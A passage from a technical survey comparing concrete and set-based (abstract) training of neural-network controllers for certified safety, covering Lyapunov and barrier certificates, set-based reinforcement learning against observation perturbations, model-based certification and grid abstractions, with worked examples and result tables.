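For output feedback, Shi and colleagues' controller was faster to verify than the baseline only when the verifier reused the boxes from training. Without them, verification took more than 12 hours, compared with 8.9 for the baseline. The verifier had a larger region to check, so the slower time doesn't show that certified training made the controller harder to verify. But the 11-fold speedup depends on both the controller and the stored partition, and training had already done some of the verifier's work by producing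 that partition.

A better test would keep CT-BaB's boxes, splitting and region term but replace the certified bound in each box with the worst violation that a search finds there. Any remaining difference would come from the objective. The ablations change only how CT-BaB splits its boxes. They show that abstract training needs good splitting on this quadrotor, but because all three versions train on certified bounds, they don't show whether good splitting would work without abstract training.

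### Why the certified region grew

In lane following, abstract training reduced the reward by 44%. Here it produced larger guarantees, partly because the loss directly penalises small regions, which are the cautious solution in this setting. The two failed splitting rules show that this penalty isn't enough by itself. Their bounds were looser, and the optimiser shrank the region almost to nothing despite the penalty.

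The Lyapunov condition also covers only one step, so error doesn't build up over a run. Training can split each box until the bound is tight enough. The remaining error has to be smaller than the drop in V, so a controller that brings the system back faster is easier to certify. As with k = 1, better performance then goes with easier verification.

The comparison is also between certified regions rather than true regions of attraction. The baseline's quadrotor may return to hover from many states outside its certified region, which has a volume of 3.29. If so, CT-BaB could have enlarged the guarantee mainly by reducing verification error, without stabilising many more states. Simulating both controllers from random states in B would help separate the two effects.

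Concrete training can produce much larger regions when the training states are well chosen. In the first stage, Li and colleagues train on samples from both inside and outside the current estimate of the region, and expand the training box to include the states that converging trajectories pass through. They then train on counterexamples. On the cart-pole, all five runs succeeded, and the average certified region was 330 times as large as the one from CT-BaB's single success. No run succeeded when they skipped the first stage.

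Their systems run in continuous time and CT-BaB's in discrete time, so the regions aren't strictly comparable. Verifying an example cart-pole controller took about 21 hours. For the planar quadrotor, their region was about 150,000 times as large as CT-BaB's, but they could check it only by searching for counterexamples. Still, the cart-pole result shows that training on certified bounds isn't necessary for a large certified region. The source of the training states may matter more, and the main benefit of abstract training may be to limit the computation needed for the proof.

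### Contraction and barrier certificates

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) train controllers for a related property, contraction. A closed loop is *contracting* if any two of its trajectories approach each other exponentially fast, which lets a controller follow a moving target as well as return to a fixed point. They train one network as the controller and another to measure the distance between states. Training minimises a CROWN-based bound on the contraction condition, and a loss of zero proves that the condition holds throughout a region.

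Much of the work went into rewriting the condition so that the bounds lose less of the dependence between variables. In a one-variable example, interval arithmetic bounds the usual expression between −5.75 and 1.5, and an algebraically identical one between −5 and 0. Contraction requires a value of zero or less, so only the second bounds prove it.

The test system was a quadrotor with ten state variables. Training began with a region 1% of the target size in each dimension and enlarged it whenever the loss reached zero. Training reached the full region in 644 seconds with only 100 boxes, all made by splitting the region along the roll and pitch angles. Two important limitations are that there is no proof that trajectories stay in the region where the condition holds, and that the controller's actions are unbounded.

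In simulation, some trajectories left the region, and the controller brought them back. Harapanahalli and colleagues suggest that the overestimated bounds may have made the controller more robust than their method can certify. But they don't compare this controller with one trained on sampled states, which might recover just as well.

In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) train a proof of safety, called a *barrier certificate*, without changing the system. The certificate is a function that is positive on every unsafe state and zero or negative on every starting state. Wherever it equals zero, it must decrease along the system's motion, so no trajectory from a starting state can reach an unsafe one.

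The loss adds up certified violations of these three conditions, and a loss of zero proves safety. The third condition is the hardest to bound because the surface where the function equals zero moves after every update. Each training iteration encloses this surface again by splitting the state space and discarding the pieces that can't contain any of it.

Training a barrier certificate can only make the proof succeed, because the system's behaviour is fixed and training can't change the actual violation. CT-BaB trains the controller and the Lyapunov function V together, so some of its gain may come from a V that is easier to bound rather than from a better controller. Retraining only V on certified bounds, with the baseline's controller held fixed, would show how much of the gain comes from V.

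## Reinforcement learning with sets of perturbed observations

Because sensors are never exact, a controller should act sensibly for every state it might observe. If each reading can be off by up to ε, these states form a box around the true one. The box is an abstract state, but here the system is in one definite state and only the controller's information about it is uncertain.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studies the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the observation from the box at every step. They prove that the adversary can lower the *return* (the total discounted reward) by at most a constant times the largest change it can cause in the controller's action probabilities. This is a reason to train controllers whose actions barely change within the box. However, the bound is very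 loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is informative only if the probabilities change by less than about one percentage point.

*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2026) encloses every action that the box of observations can produce and penalises the size of the enclosure. It extends a method for classifiers from *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024). That paper notes that networks trained on adversarial examples remain hard to verify because of large approximation errors, and aims for networks that a fast verifier can check without branch and bound.

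### Enclosing the possible actions

The method builds on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains two networks together. The *actor* is the controller, and the *critic* estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state. Training moves the critic's estimate towards a target y, which is the reward just received plus the critic's discounted estimate for the next state. It also adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimated returns. The actor always outputs the same action for the same observation, which may be a handicap here, because Zhang and colleagues prove that a randomised controller can sometimes outperform every deterministic one.

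Wendl and colleagues represent sets as *zonotopes*. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁ to g_q, called generators, and it contains every point

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + β_q g_q, with each β between −1 and 1

One of their examples is a hexagon centred at the origin, with generators (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Adding up the generators' absolute values in each coordinate shows that it extends 2 from the centre horizontally and 1 vertically. A linear layer that rotates the plane by 45 degrees turns the generators into about (0.71, 0.71), (0, 0.71) and (0.71, 0), so the hexagon now extends 1.41 in each direction. The rotation adds no error. If we drew a box around the original hexagon and rotated that instead, the result would extend 2.12 in each direction, which is the wrapping effect again.

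Nonlinear layers add error because they need a relaxation. For a ReLU, the method uses the same parallel lines as DeepZ. The error in each coordinate becomes a new generator. If that error is at most 0.35 either way, the hexagon gains the generators (0.35, 0) and (0, 0.35) and extends about 1.76 in each direction.

The box of observations is a zonotope, with one generator of length ε for each state variable. Passing it through the actor gives the enclosure of the possible actions. For a system with two state variables and one action, and an actor with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, the enclosure has up to 99 generators.

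### A loss on the centre and the width

The critic's loss is

½(c_Q − y)² + (η_Q/ε) · ln(d_Q)

Here c_Q is the centre of the enclosure of the critic's outputs, d_Q is its width and η_Q is a weight. The first part makes the centre accurate and the second narrows the enclosure. The actor maximises

c_Q − (η/ε) · [ω · ln(d_A) + (1 − ω) · ln(d_Q)]

where d_A is the width of the action enclosure. If there are several actions, their logarithms are added up. With ω = 1, only the action width counts, and the critic can learn from single points in the ordinary way, which is cheaper. With ω = 0, variation in the actions costs something only if it changes the critic's estimate. This depends on a critic that registers real differences between actions, and one trained to have very narrow outputs may not. When Wendl and colleagues raised η_Q from 0.01 to 1, training had trouble converging and the agents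 did worse under small observation errors.

Because of the logarithm, halving the action width lowers the penalty by the same amount whether the width is 2 or 0.002. A controller that ignored its observations would have zero width and drive the penalty to minus infinity, whereas DiffReach's log(1 + V) can't fall below zero. The return therefore has to keep the actor from becoming such a controller, which is the equivalent of k = 0 in the one-dimensional example. Training was stable with moderate values of η, but very large values slowed or prevented convergence.

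Koller and colleagues call the derivative of such a loss a *gradient set*, in which each point of the enclosure has its own gradient. Suppose the possible actions run from 0.2 to 0.6, so the centre is 0.4 and the only generator is 0.2. The derivative of ln(d_A) with respect to the generator is 1/0.2 = 5. Wendl and colleagues set both η and ε to 0.1 in training, which gives the penalty a weight of 1. If the critic's estimate rises with the action at a slope of 1, training pushes the centre up with strength 1, the upper end down with strength 4 and the lower end up with strength 6, so the set shifts upwards as it contracts.

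Koller and colleagues contrast this with interval training, where one worst-case output determines the gradient. But the weights still receive a single ordinary gradient, the sum of the contributions from the centre and the generators, which is the same gradient that backpropagation through the zonotope calculation would give. So the main difference is in the loss, which penalises the size of the whole set instead of its worst point.

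### Sets in the networks, single states in the simulator

The simulator receives only the centre of the action enclosure, plus random noise for exploration, and returns one next state. Training then draws a new box of observations around that state. Each run is therefore a concrete trajectory, and the enclosures bound the networks' outputs at each step but not the closed loop's behaviour over time. In this respect the method is less abstract than Shen and Chou's, which penalises the closed-loop reachable sets.

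The sets have some influence even on the concrete trajectory, because the centre isn't always the action the actor would choose. If a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, its output at the middle of that range is 0, but the centre of its enclosure is 0.25. This is also the ReLU's average output over the range, and Wendl and colleagues prove that the centre equals the average for any input range. The simulator therefore receives something like the average action over the box of observations.

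Because this method propagates sets only through the networks, it works with any simulator, including one that no verifier can analyse. However, a narrow action enclosure doesn't guarantee a narrow reachable set. Suppose the controller in the one-dimensional example observes x with an error of up to 0.02. For a given true state, the possible actions span 0.04 with k = 1 but only 0.02 with k = 0.5. If the system starts within 0.1 of zero, after three steps it is within 0.02 of zero with k = 1 but only within 0.03 with k = 0.5. Penalising the action width therefore favours the weaker controller, although its reachable set is larger.

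### Certified returns

Wendl and colleagues tested the method on a quadrotor that moves only vertically, a planar quadrotor with six state variables, an inverted pendulum, and a unicycle that has to drive around a square obstacle. The reward is minus a weighted distance from the target, with an extra penalty for hitting the obstacle. The baselines, which all use concrete training, are standard DDPG, three forms of adversarial training (Naive, Grad and MAD), and RORL, which smooths the controller using adversarial observations. The three adversarial training methods differ in how they search the box for a harmful observation. MAD, from Zhang and colleagues, looks for the one that changes the action most.

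After training, the reachability tool CORA computes the closed loop's reachable sets, allowing a new observation error at every step. Adding up the worst reward in each set gives a certified lower bound on the worst-case return. This bound can be too pessimistic even if every set is exact, because the worst states at different times may not lie on the same trajectory.

The set-based agents could be verified for observation errors up to nine times as large as the baselines could. The paper shows the certified returns only as curves, so the typical gain is harder to state. On the vertical quadrotor, verification still succeeded for errors of 0.15, although the agent was trained with errors of 0.1.

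None of the three adversarial methods improved on standard DDPG's certified return, but agents trained with Naive and Grad beat standard ones under the attack they had trained on. Wendl and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects only against its own attack. Verification error could also explain the result, since a low certified return doesn't prove that any observation would harm the agent.

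The next table gives the time each of four tools needed to verify an agent on the unicycle task.

| Verifier | Standard agent | Set-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 s | 2 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 s | 21 s |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 4 s |
| NNV | no proof | 1,903 s |

The set-based agent was easier to verify with every tool, including those that don't rely on zonotopes. The interval-trained classifiers didn't transfer this well to another verifier. The improvement was largest with CORA, which uses the same kind of sets as the training.

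### Nominal return and training time

Penalising only the action width (ω = 1) produced the most cautious agents. They had the highest certified return under large observation errors, but could do worse than standard agents when errors were small or absent. The vertical quadrotor, for example, moved more slowly and reached its goal later. Shifting some of the penalty to the critic's outputs recovered the return under small errors, and the agents were still much more robust to large errors than the baselines.

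A set-based critic is computationally demanding, partly because training must store whole action enclosures, not just single actions. The table gives training times in seconds per ten episodes. Training for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, ran on a different computer.

| Task | Standard | Adversarial | Set-based actor | Set-based actor and critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical quadrotor | 1.58 | 1.98–2.10 | 2.77 | 7.92 |
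| Pendulum | 1.82 | 2.02–2.04 | 2.87 | 7.66 |
| Unicycle | 2.35 | 2.84–2.89 | 4.35 | 12.43 |
| Hopper | 44.70 | 58.88–134.07 | 343.56 | not reported |

A set-based actor takes less than twice as long to train as a standard one on the three small systems, but nearly eight times as long on Hopper.

No existing verifier can compute reachable sets for Hopper, so Wendl and colleagues tested the agents on it with random observation errors and the MAD attack. The set-based agents had better worst-case returns than the adversarially trained ones, even with no observation error. These returns come from simulation, so tighter bounds can't explain the improvement.

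### The same penalty on concrete points

Zhang and colleagues had earlier compared concrete and abstract training, penalizing the largest change in the action within the box in both cases. The concrete version uses a noisy gradient method to search for the observation that causes this change. The abstract version bounds the change with a relaxation of the network. They used the learning algorithms DDPG and PPO on simulated robots and a pendulum. The table gives the average return under the strongest of five attacks.

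| Task and algorithm | No penalty | Concrete search | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 733 | 1,403 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 914 | 2,468 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 884 | 6,074 | 4,690 |
| Ant, DDPG | 142 | 2,007 | 1,820 |
| Hopper, DDPG | 606 | 1,609 | 1,202 |
| Pendulum, DDPG | 92 | 423 | 1,000 |
| Reacher, DDPG | −27.9 | −12.1 | −12.4 |
| Walker2d, DDPG | 790 | 1,210 | 1,986 |

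The concrete search did better on six of the eight, although the differences on Ant and Reacher are small compared with the variation between episodes. This may be because the relaxation overestimates the change in the action, so it also penalises controllers that are already robust. The relaxation did much better on the pendulum and gave the most robust agents on a set of Atari games. These returns were measured under attack, so they don't show which version would be easier to verify.

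Both versions did much better than training on attacked observations. When PPO trained on Hopper with attacks on half of its steps, its return without any attack fell from 3,168 to 174. The adversarial baselines of Wendl and colleagues appear to train this way. If so, their comparison varies both the penalty on changes in action and the use of sets to compute it at once.

### Robot policies that use a camera

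In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (August 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues work with a robot arm that acts on camera images and learns by imitation, not reinforcement. A fixed camera can shift slightly over time, and the shifted image can change the robot's actions. In this study, the camera shifts by up to 1 degree and 1 millimetre along each axis.

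Passing a set through the large image network would take too long and give bounds too loose to use. Huang and colleagues therefore freeze that network and compress its 1,024 outputs to 32 numbers. They measure how far camera shifts move these numbers and choose a box wide enough to contain the changes for 95% of the states they tested. They then use zonotopes to propagate the box through the rest of the policy, which outputs the next ten actions. Training penalizes the average width of the resulting enclosures only while it is above a target, so narrowing them further brings no benefit.

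They fine-tuned the same policy in four ways, with the same data and training budget. *Imitation only* adds no penalty. *Consistency* rewards similar actions for the original and shifted images. *Adversarial* penalises the largest change in the actions that a search finds within the box, and *set-based* penalises the width of the enclosure. The last two differ only in the source of the penalty, so they provide the comparison missing for CT-BaB. The figures are medians over three runs, in units of the robot's commands.

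| Training | Half-width of enclosure | Largest change found by search | Ratio | 99% radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 650 | 0.623 | 933 | 0.191 |
| Consistency | 653 | 0.635 | 935 | 0.201 |
| Adversarial | 483 | 0.398 | 1,224 | 0.138 |
| Set-based | 2.5 | 0.157 | 16 | 0.111 |

Adversarial training reduced the change found by search by about a third but left the enclosure almost as loose as before. Set-based training reduced that change by three quarters and the enclosure's width by a factor of 260, so most of the certified improvement came from lower verification error.

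Set-based training also beat adversarial training on the concrete measure, even though set-based training didn't optimise it directly. This may be partly because of the penalty's target. The description implies that both methods had the same target, and if so, the adversarial penalty would have switched off sooner, because a change found by search is much smaller than the enclosure's width. But a stricter target for adversarial training might have reduced skill too much, since one of its three runs already fell short of the required 85% success rate.

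Even after set-based training, the enclosure is 16 times as wide as the largest change the search found, so Huang and colleagues use sampling to get a probabilistic guarantee. They take 200 starting situations, apply one random camera shift to each, and record the largest change in the actions. The second-largest of these 200 values is the 99% radius in the table. In a new situation with a shift drawn from the same distribution, the change stays within this radius with at least 99% probability. The guarantee doesn't cover the worst possible shift, and it limits changes in the actions without showing where the arm ends up. It would hold however the policy was trained, so set-based training contributes by making the radius smaller.

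On ten tasks with one run each, the radius was typically about half as large as after training on randomly altered images alone. But the success rate with an unshifted camera fell on six of the tasks, in one case from 78% to 48%, and rose on three. Some policies may therefore have smaller radii because they respond less to the camera image. The effect was extreme when Huang and colleagues skipped the compression and applied the penalty to all 1,024 image features. Training reached the target widths, but the best policy succeeded in only about half its attempts, and with tighter targets no policy succeeded at all.

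## Training on abstractions of a learned environment model

Set-based policy gradients enclose the controller's possible actions but not their effects on the system. Flow* and CROWN can propagate a set through the dynamics, but they need equations or a network to analyse. If the equations are unknown, one option is to learn a model from recorded transitions and pass the abstract states through it.

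Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri describe a system of this kind, CAROL, in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, which first circulated in 2023. Like the methods in the previous section, CAROL addresses sensor readings that are off by up to ε, but it bounds the return over several steps instead of the change in a single action.

### From a worst-case return to a loss

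In each round of training, CAROL records transitions from the real environment and fits a network that predicts the next state and the reward. It then updates the controller many times using this model. Each update starts from a recorded state and runs the model twice. An ordinary rollout gives the return R_o without observation errors. An abstract rollout gives R_min, a lower bound on the return under the worst observation errors. At every step of the abstract rollout, CAROL does the following:

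1. It widens the box of possible states by ε to get the possible observations.
2. It passes the observations through the controller to get a box of actions.
3. It passes the states and actions through the model, and widens the resulting boxes by ε_E, an estimate of the model's error.
4. It adds the box of possible rewards to a running total, whose lower end becomes R_min.

The controller then minimises

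ordinary loss + λ · (R_o − R_min − Δ)

where Δ is the drop in return that the user will tolerate. The weight λ rises while the drop exceeds Δ and falls once it is smaller, so the pressure fades when the controller meets the requirement. This loss changes only the controller's weights. The model's weights depend only on how well it fits the data, so training can't tighten the bounds by making the model understate how far states spread.

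Yang and colleagues work through a small example. The state s starts at 1, the action equals the observed state, and the next state is s plus the action plus noise that averages zero. The reward is also s plus the action, and observations can be off by up to 0.5. Without the noise, the first reward and the next state both lie between 1.5 and 2.5. The second observation then lies between 1 and 3, and the second reward between 2.5 and 5.5. The two-step return is therefore at least 4, compared with 6 with perfect observations. This bound is exact, because an adversary that always subtracts 0.5 from the observation achieves it.

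Intervals do much worse for a controller that corrects errors, as in the one-dimensional example. If the action is minus the observation, the state stays within 0.5 of zero without noise, but the interval bound grows from 0.5 after one step to 1.5 after two, 3.5 after three and 7.5 after four.

CAROL avoids this growth in training by using one-step abstract rollouts. As a result, the loss doesn't account for an observation error that does little harm at first but makes the robot fall later. CAROL uses intervals for training and CROWN for the longer rollouts in the final check.

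### What the theorem assumes about the model

Yang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≥ R̂ − √(Var/(δN)) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)^T)·C

Here R is the controller's expected return against the worst adversary, and R̂ is the average of R_min over N abstract rollouts of T steps. Var is the variance of R_min, and C is a remainder that depends on T. The theorem assumes that the real and learned dynamics both have Gaussian noise, independent across state variables. It also assumes that, for any state and action, the model's prediction is within ε_E of the real outcome with probability at least 1 − δ_E.

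The last term allows for the chance that the model error exceeds ε_E at some step. The experiments use δ_E = 0.1, so the factor multiplying C is 0.1 for one step, 0.65 for ten and 0.88 for twenty. The certified returns in the experiments are R̂ without either term subtracted, so they are higher than the bound the theorem guarantees.

### Returns on simulated robots

The tests compare CAROL with three baselines on four walking or running robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. MBPO, CAROL's base algorithm, also learns a model but trains the controller only on concrete states. The other two baselines, SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO, already use some abstract training, but neither passes sets through the environment. SA-PPO uses Zhang and colleagues' relaxation penalty from the previous section, and RADIAL-PPO trains on a bound on the loss over the box of observations.

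The three robust methods used observation errors of 0.075 on Hopper and HalfCheetah and 0.05 on Ant and Walker2d during training. The table gives average returns in the real simulator, first without an attack and then under the MAD attack with errors of the same size.

| Task | MBPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,246 / 2,874 | 3,424 / 3,214 | 3,547 / 3,100 | 3,290 / 3,201 |
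| Ant | 4,052 / 406 | 5,369 / 5,327 | 4,694 / 4,479 | 5,697 / 5,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,706 / 2,315 | 3,194 / 3,232 | 3,687 / 3,410 | 5,822 / 3,962 |
| Walker2d | 3,816 / 3,617 | 4,272 / 4,444 | 2,935 / 3,023 | 3,784 / 3,774 |

CAROL beats MBPO under attack on all four tasks, by a wide margin on Ant. But SA-PPO does almost as well on Ant, which suggests that most of the robustness there comes from bounding the controller rather than from following sets through the model. Without an attack, CAROL's return on HalfCheetah is 24% below MBPO's, although it varies a lot between episodes.

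For the certified returns, Yang and colleagues reduced the observation error to 1/255, 13 to 19 times smaller than in training. They plot the results without giving the numbers. CAROL's certified returns are higher than MBPO's, but the bounds stop being useful at about 10 steps on Ant and 20 on HalfCheetah, while a standard episode lasts up to 1,000 steps.

SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO don't learn a model, so to compare them with CAROL, Yang and colleagues trained five separate models on data from random policies and checked every controller on those. CAROL's certified returns were again the highest. Setting ε_E, the allowance for model error, to zero raised the bounds but barely changed the gaps between methods, so CAROL's advantage doesn't depend on that allowance.

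The difference between the certified and attacked returns is not an estimate of the verification error, because the two returns use different observation errors. In a few example runs, Yang and colleagues plot the certified bound next to the return under attack from the same starting state, and the gap widens with the horizon. They suggest this may be because the attack is too weak to find the worst case, or because over-approximation and model error accumulate.

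### Treating the learned network as the system

Wu and colleagues get proofs over 50 to 80 steps, on simpler systems than Ant. One reason is that their curriculum trains on the bounds at every horizon up to the target, while CAROL trains on one step. They also adjust the weight on the bounds to keep the bound loss in proportion to the ordinary loss, so training still works to remove a certified violation when only a small one is left.

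When a controller passes verification from some starting cells but not others, the method keeps it for the cells that pass and trains another for the rest. At run time, the starting state determines which controller to use. With only one controller, the verified share of the starting set falls from 100% to 97.6% for the planar quadrotor with fixed obstacles and to 96.9% with moving ones. Both figures are still far higher than those for the concrete controllers, so using several controllers explains little of the advantage on these tasks. Using several matters much more for a quadrotor with 12 state variables, where a single controller was verified on only 74.7% of the set.

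These proofs hold only for the learned network. Wu and colleagues make no allowance for the network's error, whereas CAROL adds an estimate of it. The networks Wu and colleagues use are tiny, with two layers of 8 neurons for lane following and two of 6 for the planar quadrotor. Small networks are easier to bound but may fit the equations less well. A smaller model can therefore reduce verification error while increasing model error, and the certified figures reflect only the reduction in verification error.

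The original equations are known in these experiments, so a verifier could in principle bound the network's error over the relevant states and add that bound to every box, as Shen and Chou suggest for their learned models.

### A better certificate for a worse controller

With a learned model, the ordering from the first section (sampled ≤ actual ≤ certified violation) holds only inside the model. The real system's violation can be larger than the certified one.

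Suppose the learned model in the one-dimensional example is still x′ = x + u, but the real system responds more strongly, with x′ = x + 2.5u. The verifier tracks u = −kx exactly, so there is no verification error on the model. The system starts within 0.1 of zero and must stay within 0.2.

| k | Certified half-width after three steps | Real half-width after three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.0016 |
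| 1 | 0 | 0.3375 |

Training against the model raises k from 0.5 to 1. This change shrinks the certified set to a point, but it makes the real system, which was safe at k = 0.5, unsafe.

An allowance for model error helps only if it covers the errors that occur under the new controller. Suppose we measure the error while running a controller with k = 0.1. Its actions never exceed 0.01, so the model is off by at most 0.015. With this allowance, verification would show that k = 1 keeps the state within 0.015 of zero after the first step. But a real run with k = 1 that starts at 0.1 goes to −0.15, 0.225 and −0.3375. Measuring the error again on this run would give values up to 0.3375, showing that the allowance of 0.015 was too small.

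CAROL's error estimate may be too low for the states a trained controller visits. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure the largest error over all states and actions, so they measure errors along runs of random policies and use a value that covers 90% of them. A trained Ant moves quickly through states that random actions may rarely reach, and the model could be much less accurate there. Optimisation can make this worse because it favours controllers with good bounds, including those whose bounds are good only because the model is wrong.

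### Calibrated error bounds

*Conformal prediction* replaces the rough estimate with a bound that has a known success rate, set in the same way as the 99% radius for camera-based policies. With 1,000 errors from runs held out of training and a target of 90%, the bound is the 901st smallest error. The guarantee holds for any model and dynamics, provided that a new run and the held-out runs are *exchangeable*. In practice, this usually means that they come from the same distribution, which here requires that they use the same controller.

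Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), a group that overlaps with Wu and colleagues, use this in a system called ReCORS, described in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*. ReCORS runs the learned model from a known starting state and draws a box around each predicted state, wide enough to cover the calibrated error at that step. It measures the error of the whole prediction up to that step, so it doesn't have to compute each box from the previous one, which would cause the wrapping effect.

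The boxes have to hold at every step of a run. The simplest way to allow a 10% chance of failure over 50 steps is to allow 0.2% at each step. With 1,000 calibration runs, each step's bound is then the second-largest error, and runs longer than 100 steps have no finite bound. Ma and colleagues also try calibrating whole trajectories at once, but in most cases the results are nearly the same.

They then check 2,000 new starting states and count those whose boxes all avoid the unsafe set. Their theorem gives

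probability of safety ≥ (share that pass − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ)

With N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee is at most 83%, even if every starting state passes. This is much weaker than Wu and colleagues' 100%, but it applies to the real system.

The theorem assumes that the 90% success rate holds for each starting state, but standard conformal prediction guarantees it only on average. The average is enough for a slightly weaker result. If at most 10% of runs leave their boxes, we can subtract 0.1 from the share that pass instead of multiplying it by 0.9.

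During training, a second network predicts the width of the error, which makes the boxes differentiable. The safety loss includes the worst breach in any box up to the current horizon, which grows as training goes on. ReCORS also retrains the environment model in every round on data from the latest controller, which reduces mismatches like the one in the example above.

The optimiser can lower this safety loss by shrinking the predicted widths instead of improving the controller. A separate term penalises widths that cover too few of the observed errors. The final check uses bounds calibrated on separate runs, so it doesn't depend on the predicted widths.

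In seven experiments, Ma and colleagues compared ReCORS with five safe reinforcement learning methods that train on concrete states. On the cart-pole, ReCORS had a high guarantee for at least 50 steps, while none of the five baselines had a useful one beyond 20. Two baselines matched ReCORS's guarantees on some quadrotor tasks, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost still and earned very little reward. Training on concrete states thus produced the equivalent of k = 0 here. On HalfCheetah, two baselines earned more reward than ReCORS but had weaker guarantees.

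ReCORS also rarely broke the safety constraints in much longer simulated runs, either far less often than the baselines or about as often as the best of them. The improvement therefore appears in simulation as well as in the bounds. But ReCORS and the baselines differ in their whole training method, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from training on calibrated boxes.

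Other recent work differs mainly in how it tries to keep the calibration valid. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) plans with a model learned from images. It calibrates on the expert runs that also supplied the model's training data, because their transitions resemble those that occur during planning. However, if the model was trained on the same transitions, its errors on them will probably be smaller than on new ones. The target success rate is also only 60% on the rope task, one of three.

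*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses a calibration score that a new controller can affect only through the model error. This makes the score depend less on the controller, but in the one-dimensional example the model error grew when k changed from 0.1 to 1. Recalibrating after the last change to the controller avoids the problem, if it is safe to run the new controller on the real system to collect the data.

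## Training on a finite grid of abstract states

All the verifiers described so far must enclose the outputs of a neural network, which can add a large share of the verification error. Another line of work avoids this step by changing the controller. It divides the state space into a grid of boxes, called cells, and tells the network only which cell the state is in. Every state in a cell then gets the same action, and the verifier can find that action by running the network once.

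In *Learning on Abstract Domains*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed training reinforcement learning controllers on a finite grid of abstract states. For each state variable, the network receives the lower and upper bounds of the current cell, so a system with two state variables needs four inputs. One of their examples is the mountain car, which has to swing back and forth in a valley to climb out. If its position is 0.19, its velocity is 0.01 and the cells measure 0.2 by 0.02, the network receives 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.02. Nearby cells have similar inputs, so the network can generalise to cells never visited in training.

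The rest of the training is standard and works with common algorithms such as DDPG. The simulator applies the action to the actual state and returns the next actual state and a reward, so the transitions are still concrete and the loss includes no bounds. The grid removes the network's part of the verification error by design, whereas the other methods have to reduce it through training. However, the network learns each cell's action from the states it visited there, so the action may not suit the worst state in the cell.

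In the one-dimensional example, x′ = x + u, a grid controller can use two cells, from −0.1 to 0 and from 0 to 0.1, with action 0.05 in the left cell and −0.05 in the right one. Each cell then moves to the interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which lies inside the two cells, so x stays within 0.1 of zero forever. By contrast, the crude interval verifier couldn't prove even three safe steps for the best controller, u = −x. The drawback is that x never settles under the grid controller. Starting from 0.02, x alternates between 0.02 and −0.03, while u = −x brings it to zero in one step.

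### From cells to a transition graph

A finite grid also allows *model checking*, which exhaustively searches a graph of states for paths that break a property. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) builds the graph one cell at a time, starting with the cell that contains the initial states. It looks up the cell's action, computes a box around all possible next states, and draws an arrow to every cell the box overlaps. It then does the same for each new cell.

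Take the mountain car cell with position p from 0 to 0.2 and velocity v from 0 to 0.02, where the network chooses the action 0.001, a push to the right. The dynamics are

p′ = p + v

v′ = v + 0.001 − 0.0025·cos(3p)

The next position lies between 0 and 0.22. Over this cell, cos(3p) falls from 1 to about 0.825, so the lowest next velocity is 0 + 0.001 − 0.0025 = −0.0015 and the highest is about 0.02 + 0.001 − 0.0021 = 0.0189. (The paper prints −0.0035 to 0.0165 instead. Those numbers would fit an action of −0.001 with the cosine fixed at 1, so this is presumably a slip.)

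If all the cells are 0.2 by 0.02, this box overlaps four of them: the original cell and its neighbours to the right, below, and below right. The true set of next states has an area of about 0.0040, the box 0.0045, and the four cells together 0.0160. Nearly all of the error therefore comes from rounding the box outwards to whole cells, which happens at every step.

Jin and colleagues find the edges of the box with a numerical optimiser from the SciPy library. It can stop at a local maximum, so the box isn't guaranteed to contain every next state, whereas the bounds from CROWN and Flow* are. This is unlikely to matter for dynamics as simple as these.

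The graph can be used to check properties that can't be expressed with a reachable set over a fixed number of steps, such as "the car always reaches the hilltop eventually". But these properties are sensitive to rounding. The cell above is one of its own successors, so the graph contains a path that stays in it forever and never reaches the top. No real run can do this, because gravity outweighs the push here. The car loses more than 0.001 of velocity per step and leaves the cell within 19 steps. Jin, Zhang and colleagues had already seen a property of this kind fail for a pendulum, which they blamed on the over-approximation.

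### How fine the grid has to be

The grid's *granularity* is the width of its cells in each dimension. Coarser cells make the graph smaller but restrict the controller and add more rounding error. In the 2021 experiments, three grids of different granularity gave almost the same reward on a pendulum, but coarser grids did worse on the mountain car and cart-pole.

The next table shows how granularity affected verification on the cart-pole. The cell widths are listed in the order of cart position, cart velocity, pole angle, and pole angular velocity. The property is that the cart stays on its track and the pole's angle stays below a limit, in radians. Each row has its own trained controller.

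| Cell widths | Angle below 0.209 | Angle below 0.22 | Cells searched | Time for the 0.22 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.001, 0.01 | fails | fails | 450,000 | 12 min |
| 0.001, 0.01, 0.001, 0.01 | fails | proved | 510,000 | 13 min |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.01 | fails | proved | 350,000 | 8 min |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | unfinished | unfinished | 1,000,000 (limit) | 22 min |

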